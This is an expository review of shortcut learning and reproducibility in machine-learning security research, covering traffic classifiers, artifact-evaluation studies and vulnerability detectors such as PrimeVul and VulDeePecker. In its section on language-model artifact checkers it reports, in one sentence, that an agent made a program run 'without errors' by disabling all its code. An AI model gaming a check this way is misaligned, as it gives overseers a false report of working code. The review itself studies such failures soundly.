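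The model found a few port scans, and the tree suggests it did so by checking for a missing second packet. That was enough to identify most scans in the training data, because they consisted of a single packet, but most scans on the campus network had a second packet.

Kitsune, an anomaly detector by Mirsky and colleagues, learns what normal traffic looks like and gives unusual traffic a high score. Jacobs and colleagues studied how it detects Mirai, malware that infects devices such as cameras and uses them to attack other machines. Judging by the tree, Kitsune's score depended mainly on the number of packets in a given time. The recorded attack sent about six times as many packets per second as the normal traffic, and when Jacobs and colleagues spread the attack's packets out over time, the scores fell into the normal range. High volume is a real symptom of many attacks, so calling this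 a shortcut seems too harsh, but Kitsune would probably miss an attacker who sends packets slowly. Jacobs and colleagues add that it might detect other attacks if its training data represented them well.

### What a reproduced score confirms

Jacobs and colleagues attribute all these failures to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when the data and the test score do not determine which of many possible models it produces. A network that recognises VPN traffic and one that recognises missing Ethernet headers would both score well on the VPN dataset, and the usual procedure does not favour the first.

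A reproduced score confirms the computation, but a second team that uses the same data repeats any flaw in that data. The usual test on examples held out from training doesn't expose the flaw either, because those examples share it. For example, the VPN recordings lacked Ethernet headers in both the training and test sets.

Jacobs and colleagues needed both the research artifacts and an explanation to find out whether the models detected anything useful. They needed published models for Trustee to query and the original recordings to look up byte 49. They needed the explanation to choose the right test. If they had just run the Heartbleed program another 1,000 times, it would have left its connections open as before, and the forest would probably have kept its perfect score.

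Testing on new traffic can sometimes expose a failure without any explanation of the model's decisions, as the campus recordings did for nPrintML. But an F1 score of 0.282 does not identify the cause, and a developer who does not know it may collect more data with the same flaw.

The problem extends beyond these few models, though it is hard to tell how far. In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, a January 2025 editorial that was not peer reviewed, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues report on nine models from eight reproducible papers, all with F1 scores close to 1. The team, which includes all six of Trustee's creators, considers none of the models credible. They call a model credible if it works in new settings and people understand how it makes its decisions.

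All nine models failed, but this result does not estimate the failure rate for the whole field. The team chose the papers informally, three of the models use CIC-IDS-2017, and one adjusts video quality, which is not a security task. The standard is also strict, because one serious flaw is enough to fail a model. Jacobs and colleagues stress that a model with no visible shortcut may still have one, so passing would be only weak evidence that a model is sound.

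Willinger and colleagues agree with much of Rudin's case for readable models, but they want to let researchers start with black boxes because experts often cannot agree on which features of network traffic matter. That is a fair point about hard problems, but it is less convincing for the VPN dataset, where the three-question tree gave the same answers as the neural network and was therefore just as accurate. A tree trained directly on that data might well have revealed the problem in 2017.

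### Collecting better data

If the data caused the problem, an obvious remedy is to collect better data. For *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues built a platform that runs data-collection programs on many machines at once, which makes it easy to change how the data is produced. They then repeatedly trained models, inspected them with Trustee and collected new data.

Their task was to detect brute-force attacks, in which a program tries one password after another on a web service. They trained four kinds of model on traffic from the UCSB campus and tested them on traffic between machines rented from three cloud providers. The table gives the F1 scores on campus training data and on cloud traffic, in that order:

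| Model | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (a neural network) | 1.00 / 0.56 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.88 / 0.94 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.00 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Random forest | 1.00 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.69 | 0.97 / 0.93 |
| TabNet (a neural network for tables) | 1.00 / 0.66 | 0.97 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

On the first dataset, all four models had perfect scores on campus but did badly in the cloud. Each of their trees first tested whether the time to live was 63 or less. Nearly all the machines that produced harmless traffic on campus had the same time to live, because the campus network has a flat structure. In the cloud, the models raised false alarms about harmless connections with other values.

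For their second dataset, Beltiukov and colleagues used a more varied mix of machines for both harmless and malicious traffic. The time to live disappeared from the top of the trees, but the cloud scores improved only a little, and for gradient boosting not at all. The trees now began with the initial window size, the amount of data the server is ready to receive when a connection starts. An overloaded server might announce a smaller window, so the feature could be weakly connected with attacks, but they judged it a shortcut, partly because the cloud scores were still poor.

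For the third dataset, the researchers changed the attack program to open a new connection for every password, which slowed it down, and added more harmless traffic of more kinds. The scores on campus fell, and the scores in the cloud rose to between 0.92 and 0.95. The trees' top splits now used packet sizes and how much they varied, which plausibly distinguishes a program that repeats the same request from a person using the service.

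A researcher who looked only at the campus scores would have preferred the first dataset, which produced the worst detectors.

Deleting the suspicious feature, the initial window size, worked less reliably. With the second dataset, the two neural networks then had cloud scores of 0.91 and 0.89, but gradient boosting had only 0.58 and the random forest 0.63.

The improvement may not be entirely due to removing shortcuts. The training data also grew from about 6,600 connections to 15,400 and then to 150,000, and the share of attacks rose from 16 to 40 percent. When Beltiukov and colleagues doubled the amount of data each time without changing how they collected it, the cloud scores reached only 0.67 to 0.82. More data is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but this comparison used far less data than the third dataset contained. The cloud traffic was also no longer a completely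 independent test, because they had used results from it in deciding to replace the second dataset.

The final models still depended on the attack program. When Beltiukov and colleagues switched the program from Patator to Hydra, the average F1 score was about 0.84. Training on attacks from both programs raised it to 0.93. Beltiukov and colleagues say they no longer see any obvious shortcuts in the models, but they do not claim that none remain.

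### Searching datasets for shortcuts

Trustee examines a trained model, so a shortcut that this particular model ignores may go unnoticed. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, search the data instead. Their tool, BiasSeeker, measures how strongly each header field X is associated with the label Y:

AMI = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label. E[I] is the mutual information expected by chance, and H is the uncertainty about the field or the label on its own. A score near 0 means the association is no stronger than chance, and a score of 1 means the field and the label determine each other. A person then reviews the highest-scoring fields and decides which have no sensible connection with the task.

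Wang and colleagues applied this to 19 public datasets of VPN traffic, malware traffic and encrypted traffic from apps. They sorted the suspicious fields into three groups:

- **Identifiers** such as addresses, ports and server names can reveal the label directly, and researchers sometimes use them to assign the labels in the first place.
- **Absolute counters** such as timestamps and sequence numbers can reveal which machine or session a packet came from. The differences between successive values are more meaningful.
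- **Network conditions** affect fields such as the time to live and the window size.

The window size, which also misled the models in the netUnicorn experiment, is a good example. Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same apps on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks, which is 0 when distributions are identical, was 2.36 for the window size and only 0.06 for the length of the packet's content.

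Identifiers and counters do the most damage when researchers split their data carelessly. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) notes that splitting packets at random can put packets from one connection in both the training and test data. A model can then recognise the connection and repeat the label it learned. Keeping all packets from a connection in the same set prevents this, but two connections from the same machine may still end up in different sets.

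To see how much models rely on such fields, Wang and colleagues hid them from a neural network and a decision tree on six of the datasets. Hiding addresses and ports lowered accuracy every time. On one VPN dataset, the neural network's accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.831 when they replaced these fields with zeros, and to 0.782 when they replaced them with random values. They report that hiding server names also lowered accuracy consistently, but in their own results the neural network improved slightly on three of the six datasets when zeros replaced the names.

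A small drop in performance is not reassuring. The VPN classifier that Jacobs and colleagues studied performed just as well after they altered three bytes, because it could use other traces of the file format. Wang and colleagues also drew their test data from the same datasets as their training data, so their results do not show whether hiding a field helps a model on a new network.

BiasSeeker can also miss combinations of fields that reveal the label, because it scores one field at a time. Suppose traffic is malicious whenever exactly one of two binary fields equals 1, and all four combinations are equally common. Each field alone reveals nothing about the label and scores about 0, although the two together determine it.

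Wang and colleagues argue against automatically deleting every suspicious field. A server name is reasonable evidence of which app produced some traffic, but poor evidence of malware, because malware makers can change it. Even an address may be useful on a factory network where the machines and their addresses rarely change, though a detector that relies on it could fail at another factory.

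## How often published security results can be recreated

Jacobs and colleagues examined models with public code and data, which most security papers lack. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, tried to recreate a decade of machine-learning results in security and succeeded with about 8 percent of the papers.

### From 744 papers to 59

The team searched four leading security conferences (USENIX Security, ACM CCS, IEEE S&P and NDSS) for papers from 2013 to 2022 that trained a machine-learning model and reported its performance. They found 744. Some of these, such as papers that use machine learning to guess passwords, are not about security models in the sense used here.

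Two reviewers checked whether each paper described its method and whether its data and code were available. If a paper had no link to its code, they looked for the code with a search engine and on the authors' websites. The team then ran the code they found. They spent up to an hour repairing code that failed, and stopped any model training after ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5 percent of the published figure.

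| Stage | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers studied | 744 | 100% |
| Code available | 298 | 40% |
| Code ran | about 132 | 18% |
| Code ran and gave the same results | 59 | 8% |

Olszewski and colleagues say that 56 percent of the code did not run, which leaves 44 percent, but elsewhere they put the share that ran at 42 percent. Their counts for the four conferences also add up to 302 papers with code instead of 298, one too many at each conference. The extra papers hardly affect the final result, because removing all four from the last row would still leave 55, or 7.4 percent of the total.

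Most of the results outside the 8 percent could not be checked, so they may still be correct. Their papers had no code, code that did not run, or code that ran without producing anything to compare. One program printed only "DONE!" The team could compare results for 70 papers, of which 59 (about 84 percent) matched and 11 differed, though papers with working code may well have been prepared more carefully than the rest.

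An hour also leaves little time to fix problems. Drebin would have failed this test because its code was unavailable, but Daoudi and colleagues replicated its detection rate after much more work.

On the other hand, a margin of 5 percent is generous for a detector. If a paper claims an accuracy of 99 percent, a second team could get 94.05 percent and still count the result as reproduced. The detector would then make almost six times as many errors as the paper claims.

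### What the papers left out

Many papers do not describe the model well enough for anyone to rebuild it. Some omit hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training. The Drebin paper, for example, does not give the value of C. Of the 744 papers, 312 gave all their hyperparameters, 165 gave some and 267 gave none. Thirty-six percent of the papers relied on a dataset that their authors had made and did not share.

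The published code was often incomplete too. Only 17 percent of the 298 artifacts included a trained model, so in most cases the team had to train one. Only 22 percent fixed which examples were for training and which for testing. Without a fixed split, a second team trains and tests on different examples, so the score can change even if the code is identical.

The most common obstacle was software that had changed since publication. Programs depend on packages that other people write and update, and many artifacts did not list the versions they needed. Some artifacts from as late as 2022 used a version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, that the standard installation tool no longer offered. Only 28 percent of the artifacts worked without repairs, and one contained more than 70 files and no instructions.

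A good written description can sometimes make up for missing code. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 63.5 percent. He succeeded more often when a paper was easy to read, stated its hyperparameters, or had authors who answered his emails. He found no clear link between his success and the release of code (p = 0.213), which makes sense because he did not use it. His success rate is not comparable with the 8 percent above, since he chose papers that interested him and set no one-hour limit.

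### Do evaluation committees help?

Many conferences now have an artifact evaluation committee, which tests the code and data of accepted papers. *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues, 2025) describes this process at a large computer-systems conference. Most evaluators are graduate students or early-career researchers. Three or four evaluators usually test each artifact, and they can ask the authors questions anonymously. The committee can award three badges: "available" if the material is permanently online, "functional" if it is complete and runs, and "reproduced" if the evaluators obtained the paper's main results.

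USENIX Security introduced a committee in 2020. Olszewski and colleagues tested whether papers at the four conferences were more likely to come with code from that year on. They randomly shuffled the data between the earlier and later periods 10,000 times, and 6.8 percent of the shuffles produced a bigger difference than the real one (p = 0.068). This was above the usual 5 percent cutoff, so the team accepted the null hypothesis that availability had not changed and concluded that the committees had yet to achieve their goals.

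This conclusion goes too far. A p-value of 0.068 means a difference this large would be fairly unusual if nothing had changed. That doesn't rule out chance, but it isn't evidence that the committees had no effect.

The test would also have had trouble detecting a real effect, because only one of the four conferences, USENIX Security, had a committee between 2020 and 2022, and it published about 31 percent of the papers in the study. If the committee had raised the share of USENIX Security papers with code by 20 percentage points, the share across all four conferences would have risen by only about 6 points. Even a smaller p-value would not have shown that the committee caused an increase, since authors may have begun sharing more code for other reasons.

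*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites the test as showing no significant improvement in the availability or functionality of artifacts, but the test covered only availability. The evidence on functionality suggests an improvement. At USENIX Security, code that the committee had evaluated ran more often than code it had not, although there were too few papers for a statistical test. Olszewski and colleagues also followed the instructions for 19 papers that the committee had evaluated in 2022 and agreed with its badges for 15 of them.

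### Four more conferences

Better evidence comes from a larger study of all kinds of security research. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, examined 2,009 papers published from 2013 to 2023 at four second-tier conferences. ACSAC and WiSec have had committees since 2017, while AsiaCCS and Euro S&P had none and served as a comparison.

Only 579 papers (29 percent) came with artifacts, and 35 percent of those artifacts ran, so 10 percent of all the papers had artifacts that ran. For 78 papers (3.9 percent), the artifacts ran and were designed to recreate the published results. Among the 324 papers on machine learning, 115 had artifacts, and 39 percent of those ran.

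The share of papers with code rose from 3.3 percent in 2013 to 50.2 percent in 2023, and the share whose code ran rose from 0.8 to 21 percent. Newer code has had less time to break, which may explain some of the second increase.

To measure the effect of evaluation, the team compared artifacts that had gone through a committee with those that had not. They calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference:

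(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ is the share of evaluated artifacts that ran, p₂ is the share of unevaluated artifacts that ran, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of artifacts in each group. At ACSAC, the interval is 7 to 54 percentage points in favour of evaluated artifacts. At WiSec, it extends from −18 to 27 points. WiSec's committee may have made no difference to whether artifacts ran, but the data are also compatible with a substantial benefit.

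ACSAC's evaluators spend a month going back and forth with authors, who can fix problems as they arise, while WiSec's evaluators test what they receive and report the outcome. Olszewski and colleagues think this explains the difference in results, which is plausible. But submission is voluntary, and authors who already have working code are probably more willing to submit it, so some of ACSAC's advantage may have nothing to do with its evaluators.

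### What a badge is worth later

A badge records what happened when the evaluators tried the artifact. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tested how well artifacts with a badge for reproduced results still work later. They took 97 from ACSAC and PETS, a privacy conference, some from 2020 and others from a recent year. They tried to run each one within about an hour, without contacting its authors.

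The team found 85 of the 97 artifacts complete. Of these, 23 required hardware or software that other researchers may not have, which left 62. The team got 43 of the 62 running, or 44 percent of all 97. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) adds that only 23 took less than ten minutes of active work, and that three had stopped working within four months of their evaluation. The team did not check whether the results still matched the papers.

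As a remedy, *Living Artifacts* (Mirkovic and Balenson, 2026) proposes that researchers keep updating published code on shared public computers. The original version would also stay available, which matters because an updated program may no longer produce the published numbers.

Artifact evaluation has spread quickly since the studies of the older papers. *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* (Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues, 2026) reports that all top-tier security conferences now evaluate artifacts. *ReproDB* (2026), a platform that gathers evaluation results from 13 conferences, finds that open-science policies most strongly influence whether authors take part.

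The share of results that committees reproduce can fall as participation grows. The statistics page *USENIX Security* lists 142 evaluated artifacts for 2024 and 394 for 2025. The number with a "reproduced" badge rose from 99 to 150, but their share fell from 70 to 38 percent. Authors can apply for the "available" badge alone, and many of the additional authors may have done so.

### The Tree of Validity

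Even a flawless artifact may not let anyone repeat the whole study. *SoK: Towards a Unified Approach of Applied Replicability for Computer Security* (Olszewski, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to describe exactly which parts a second team has repeated. It divides a study into five parts, each of which the second team can keep the same or change: the problem, the domain (the setting, such as a particular network at a particular time), the method, the data and the analysis.

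The Tree of Validity is a branching diagram of these choices. Five yes-or-no choices give 2⁵ = 32 paths. The path that keeps everything the same is reproduction, and most of the others are some kind of replication. If the authors withhold a part, nobody else can follow the paths that need it. For example, without the original code nobody can reproduce the result exactly, but another team can still write its own code and test it on the same data.

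Olszewski, Tucker and colleagues re-examined a study that used machine learning to find websites whose cookies violate European privacy law. The study had won an award for its artifact, and its model can still be retrained on the stored data. But when they tried to collect the data again, 1,032 of the 6,940 web addresses (14.9 percent) no longer worked. On a sample of sites from 2021, they found 42 percent as many advertising cookies as the original study had recorded.

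In another case, evaluators awarded a "reproduced" badge to XCHECK, a method for detecting tampering with 3D-printed medical devices. They ran its analysis on the authors' stored scans but did not print or scan any devices, so they would not have noticed an error in the scanning.

The tree is more precise than a single word like "replicated", but it forces each part into one of two categories. Daoudi and colleagues tested Drebin on a mixture of original and replacement apps, so their data were neither the same nor entirely different. The framework also doesn't specify how close two results must be to count as a match. And a team can reproduce a study exactly and still get a model that relies on a shortcut, as the network classifiers did.

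### Language models as artifact checkers

Volunteers struggle to keep up with the number of artifacts, so Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, tried to automate some of the work. The first part of their system reads the paper and its instructions and estimates whether the code is likely to run. The second is an agent that installs the code in an isolated environment and tries to fix any errors. The last looks for common research mistakes listed in *Dos and Don'ts*.

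They checked the first two parts together against 126 papers from the 744-paper study. A paper counted as runnable if following the instructions alone had been enough to get its code working.

| | Code had run | Code had not run |
|---|---|---|
| System says it runs | 9 | 11 |
| System says it does not run | 24 | 82 |

The system was right about 91 papers (72.2 percent), while always answering "does not run" would have been right about 93. It wrongly rejected 24 papers, or 19 percent of the total, although the paper's text gives about 7 percent. The 11 papers in the top right are harder to judge. The agent may have repaired some of them, but running without errors is weak evidence of that by itself. In an early trial, the agent got a program to run without errors by disabling all of its code.

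Heye and colleagues recommend the first part as a filter because it recognised almost 95 percent of the papers with runnable code. It reached that figure by rejecting only six of 130 papers, and three of those six had code that ran.

The system was better at detecting research mistakes, with an accuracy of at least 90 percent for seven kinds. However, the dataset had only 30 papers, and the team used some of them to set up the system. The team also used small language models, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4o mini, which are far behind current ones. Newer agents may be much better at installing and repairing code, but a conference would have to test them before using them.

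### Should researchers release everything?

Some security researchers have good reasons not to share their data or models. Recordings of network traffic can reveal which websites people visit and sometimes what they write. Malware collections contain working attack programs. Attackers can also use a trained detector to test changes to their malware in private until the detector misses it.

Withholding this material makes serious errors harder to find. If the VPN recordings had been available only as a table of anonymised features, people's privacy would have been better protected, but nobody could have spotted the missing headers. For malware, secrecy seems less justified when the samples already circulate widely. How much a published detector helps attackers depends largely on whether anyone uses it. The weights of a research prototype are probably not valuable to attackers, unlike those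 of a product that guards thousands of companies.

Researchers rarely make these arguments in their papers. In the 744-paper study, 269 papers did not make their data available, and 243 of them gave no reason. About 7 percent of the 269 mentioned sensitive data, and 3 percent mentioned proprietary data. Some of the researchers who gave no reason may have had equally good ones, but readers cannot tell. Olszewski and colleagues accept that privacy and intellectual property can justify withholding material, and they want the research community to decide how to judge the claims of such papers.

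Publishing code also creates risks for the people who run it, and evaluators usually check that the code works without checking that it is safe. Rani and Rossow examined the safety of 509 security artifacts in a 2026 study. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), they considered 41.6 percent of the most common warnings from automated scans to be potential security problems in practical use. One artifact in the study of second-tier conferences switched off a protection against memory attacks on the user's computer and never switched it back on.

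*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* points out that a team that cannot share a company's internal data can still publish its code and register its planned analysis in advance. It recommends that researchers state what they have withheld and why. Outsiders could then run the code on their own data to test whether the finding replicates, but they could not check whether the original numbers are correct.

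Checking a paper's original numbers requires access to the original data. For two of the papers that USENIX Security evaluated in 2022, the authors shared sensitive user data only with the evaluation committee. This allows an independent check, but later readers have to trust the committee's findings. At EuroSys, evaluators can connect remotely to the authors' machines if an artifact cannot run elsewhere. The data stay on those machines, but the authors control the computer that produces the result.

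Authors can also give access on request, which lets them check who is asking and set conditions, but this works only as long as somebody answers. Olszewski and colleagues waited months for access to some artifacts in their first study, and in the second they found that the email address for one request no longer existed.

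## Vulnerability detectors that fail on new data

Other researchers can check a published score if they have the original code and data, but even a correct score may be a poor predictor of how well the model works on other data. This problem has occurred repeatedly with models that search source code for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes an attacker can exploit.

These detectors usually classify one function (a named block of code that does one job) at a time as "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on such detectors from leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024, and found that 88 percent of them defined the task as classifying single functions.

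One example is a function in TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for small devices, that splits an array into equal parts. To check that the parts come out even, the function divides the array's size by the number of parts, num_splits. If num_splits is 0, the program crashes, so an attacker who can set it can shut the program down. A detector has to recognise this flaw from the text of the function alone.

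### Where the labels come from

Training a detector takes thousands of functions with known flaws. Labelling them by hand is slow, so most large datasets take their labels from commits (recorded changes to a program's code) that fixed a security flaw. Researchers label the old version of every function changed in such a commit as vulnerable, and the new versions and unchanged functions as safe.

A commit often changes functions that had no flaw. Suppose a programmer fixes a function that copies too much data by making it accept a size limit. Every function that calls it must now supply the limit, so the commit changes those functions too, and they all get the label "vulnerable". Other commits include spacing changes alongside the fix, and some have nothing to do with security.

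Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, also looked at how often the label "vulnerable" is correct. The table compares their figures with those of Risse, Liu and Böhme for three popular datasets:

| Dataset | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 39% |
| Devign | 24% | 47% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% |

Ding and colleagues took the figures for BigVul and DiverseVul from an earlier study. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, had checked 100 Devign functions and confirmed 68. These samples were small and the reviewers used different rules, but estimates from 24 to 68 percent for one dataset suggest that experts do not easily agree on which functions are vulnerable.

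### Running the published detectors again

Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, reproduced 11 detectors on their original datasets. They report results generally within 2 percent of the published ones. For example, the detector LineVul had a published F1 score of 0.91 and scored 0.92 in their run. A few differences were larger, such as a recall of 84 percent instead of 92 for SySeVR. They used only detectors with public code and left out those they could not get to work, so the study does not measure how often detectors can be reproduced.

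They then trained nine of the detectors three times each on Devign, changing only the random seed. On average, predictions for 34.9 percent of the test functions changed with the seed, and for one detector, ReVeal, half did. The F1 scores barely moved, with an average standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. A team can therefore reproduce a detector's score even when many of its predictions for individual functions change.

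The unstable verdicts were wrong 47 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for verdicts that were the same across all three seeds. A developer could train a detector with three seeds and trust only the verdicts that match, but about a third of the functions would then have no verdict.

All nine detectors agreed on only 7 percent of the test functions. This measure is strict because Steenhoek and colleagues compared only answers that were stable across random seeds, but it still means a second detector is not much use for checking the first.

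### How leakage raises a score

Vulnerability datasets are prone to data leakage, the problem that Arp and colleagues call data snooping. It happens in several ways:

- **Copies.** The same function can appear in both the training and the test data. Ding and colleagues found exact copies of 12.7 percent of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul and 18.9 percent in another dataset, CVEfixes.
- **Time.** A random split lets a model train on later code and be tested on earlier code. The training data may even contain the repaired version of a vulnerable function in the test data.
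- **Shared commits.** Programmers often fix the same mistake in several functions at once. If some of these functions end up in the training data and others in the test data, the model has already seen the answer.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 vulnerable functions, and 127 of them also appear in the training data. A detector that has memorised those 127 and detects 20 percent of the other 873 finds about 302, a recall of 30 percent. Rerunning the same code on the same split will give 30 percent again, even though the detector's recall on functions it wasn't trained on is 20 percent.

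The vulnerability detector ReVeal had a published F1 score of 0.64, but Steenhoek and colleagues got 0.56 when they reproduced it. ReVeal's creators confirmed that the original paper had a leakage error, which the reproduction had fixed. A more faithful reproduction would have repeated the error and matched the published score.

### Scores on cleaner data

Ding and colleagues built a dataset called PrimeVul to remove these problems. They combined the commits from BigVul and three other datasets and deleted duplicate functions, including those that differed only in spacing. They labelled a function as vulnerable only if it met one of two rules. The first rule required it to be the only function changed by a security commit. The second required the US National Vulnerability Database to mention the function, or to mention its file if the commit changed nothing else in that file. In manual checks,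 86 percent of the labels from the first rule and 92 percent from the second were correct. The team sorted the functions by date, using the oldest 80 percent for training and the newest 10 percent for testing, and kept functions from the same commit together.

These are the results for StarCoder2, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 score | Flaws missed |
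|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.2% | 0.683 | 69% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 0.031 | 97% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 0.181 | 90% |

The last column gives the share of vulnerable functions the detector misses when its threshold limits false alarms to 0.5 percent of the safe functions. The PrimeVul test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones. At that threshold, the detector in the bottom row would find about 72 of the vulnerable functions and raise up to 126 false alarms.

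The collapse does not show up in accuracy, which rose slightly on PrimeVul. A detector that never flagged anything in that dataset would be right 97.3 percent of the time.

The BigVul score is reproducible, but the claim that the model can find vulnerabilities did not replicate on PrimeVul. PrimeVul reuses many of the same commits. The claim failed there because PrimeVul corrects the labels, removes duplicates and tests on later code.

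It is harder to say how much each change contributed, because Ding and colleagues did not measure the effects of leakage and labelling separately. Exact copies cannot explain most of the fall, since they made up only an eighth of BigVul's vulnerable test functions. Bad training labels do not fully explain it either, because the model still did poorly after training on PrimeVul. Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul, but when Ding and colleagues trained a smaller model with a heavier penalty for mistakes on these functions, it still missed about 90 percent of them.

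### Telling a flaw from its repair

A repair often changes only a line or two, so a vulnerable function and its repaired version look very similar. A detector that responds to the flaw itself should distinguish them, while one that relies on the general look of the code will probably give both the same label.

Risse and Böhme tested six detectors on the vulnerable functions from Devign, each paired with its repaired version. The detectors had an average accuracy of 0.657 on the usual test set and 0.434 on the pairs, where random guessing would score 0.5. CodeBERT did worst, at 0.294. A detector that always gave both versions the same label would score 0.5, so CodeBERT must have reversed the labels on more pairs than it labelled correctly. Perhaps something that repairs tend to add, such as extra lines, made it more likely to label a function vulnerable. After training on pairs, the six detectors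 reached 0.598, so they could learn some of the difference between vulnerable and repaired code.

Risse and Böhme also changed the code in ways that do not affect what it does. Adding a function that does nothing lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 18.1 percentage points, depending on the detector. Inserting unrelated code as a comment, which the computer ignores, lowered it by 2.1 to 11.5 points. Training on the same kind of change recovered about two thirds of the average drop in accuracy, but training on a different kind made the drop larger, so the detectors had learned to ignore only the kind of change they were trained on.

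Ding and colleagues repeated the paired test with GPT-4, asking it to reason step by step. It judged both versions correctly in 12.9 percent of pairs, compared with 22.7 percent for random guessing. It called both versions vulnerable in 54 percent of pairs, which alone kept its score low. When it gave the two versions different answers, it was right about 61 percent of the time. It seems to have had a weak ability to tell them apart, though far too weak to rely on, so Ding and colleagues are slightly unfair in calling its performance no better than a guess.

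### What one function cannot show

The TensorFlow Lite function crashes if num_splits is 0, but the function alone does not show whether that can happen. If every caller checks the number first, there is no vulnerability.

Risse and colleagues examined 300 functions that the three datasets labelled as vulnerable and confirmed that 151 were vulnerable. In all 151 cases, a reviewer needed information from outside the function to know that the flaw was real. They also tried to invent a program in which each of 90 functions labelled as safe would be vulnerable, and succeeded for 82 of them.

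To find out how detectors could score well anyway, they trained a simple model using only how often each word appears in a function. It had an F1 score of 0.86 on BigVul, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector. LineVul's 0.92 also comes from BigVul (which Steenhoek and colleagues call MSR), so it may be weaker evidence of the model's ability to recognize vulnerabilities than it first appeared.

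The result is less striking on the other datasets. On Devign, word counts had an F1 score of 0.62 and the best detector had 0.68, but flagging every function would give about 0.65, so accuracy is a better comparison. Word counts were 63 percent accurate and the best detector was 68 percent accurate. On DiverseVul, word counts had an F1 score of 0.11, about the same as flagging every function.

Risse and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that these detectors can identify vulnerabilities in single functions, which may be too strong. A function that divides by an unchecked number is more suspicious than one that checks it first, even if nobody can be certain about either. Some words, such as the names of functions that copy data without checking its length, are also reasonable warning signs. A detector could therefore help decide which functions to inspect first. But the benchmarks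 treat its answers as final, and the drop in scores on PrimeVul suggests that the earlier high scores came largely from other patterns.

### What VulDeePecker relied on

The tests so far compare only the detectors' outputs. In *Dos and Don'ts*, Arp and colleagues used explanations and a simple baseline to investigate VulDeePecker, the neural network that processes code snippets. They used 39,757 snippets, 26 percent of them labeled "vulnerable".

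Arp and colleagues first noticed that certain buffer sizes appeared almost entirely in safe snippets. Of the 116 snippets with a buffer size of 32, 115 were safe. They then used LRP to find the ten most relevant tokens (words, numbers or symbols) in each training snippet. An opening bracket was among the top ten in 61 percent of snippets, and a placeholder called INT1 in 71 percent. Such placeholders often stand for buffer sizes, so they concluded that VulDeePecker relied on artifacts of the dataset.

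The buffer sizes are weak evidence for this. The unusual sizes occur in only a few hundred snippets, and VulDeePecker replaces numbers with placeholders before passing the code to the network, so the network could not distinguish a buffer size of 32 from one of 1,024. It may have used the pattern of placeholders instead.

The comparison with a baseline is more convincing. Arp and colleagues trained a linear SVM on short runs of three tokens, without information about their position in the snippet. At a false-alarm rate of 2.9 percent, the SVM detected 96.3 percent of the vulnerable snippets, while VulDeePecker, a network with 18 times as many parameters, detected 81.8 percent. A model can evidently score well on this dataset without following the code from beginning to end, even though the ability to do so was the main reason for using such a network.

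VulDeePecker's data preparation cuts each code snippet to 50 tokens, which can remove the length of the text that the program copies. Even an expert needs both that length and the buffer size to tell whether the text fits, so a model that still gives the right answer without them must be using something else in the snippet.

Arp and colleagues stress that they were able to reproduce the systems they studied, which they consider a sign of good academic work. Reproducing VulDeePecker allowed them to find the problem.

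### Newer systems and repeated runs

The detectors described so far are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer systems can examine whole programs, which removes one of the main objections to the older tests.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) tests several language models in different harnesses, the software that supplies a model with tools and information about a program. One program, which the paper calls Conduit, had real vulnerabilities that were not public when the models examined it. The models could not have memorised these flaws from published reports, so testing on them guards against leakage much better than removing duplicates from an old dataset does.

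The work is also harder to reproduce because the researchers withheld the program's identity, the locations of the flaws and the attack inputs. They did so because some of the flaws had not yet been fixed. They reported the flaws to the program's maintainers and published redacted prompts and overall results. Other teams can use the open-source harness on different programs, but they cannot check the original findings.

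Repeated runs of the same model also find partly different flaws. The researchers ran each model twice on the paper's benchmark and divided the number of confirmed flaws that both runs found by the number that at least one run found. The result ranged from 0.35 to 0.83 across models. On average, a single run found 68 to 91 percent of the confirmed flaws that the two runs found together, depending on the model.

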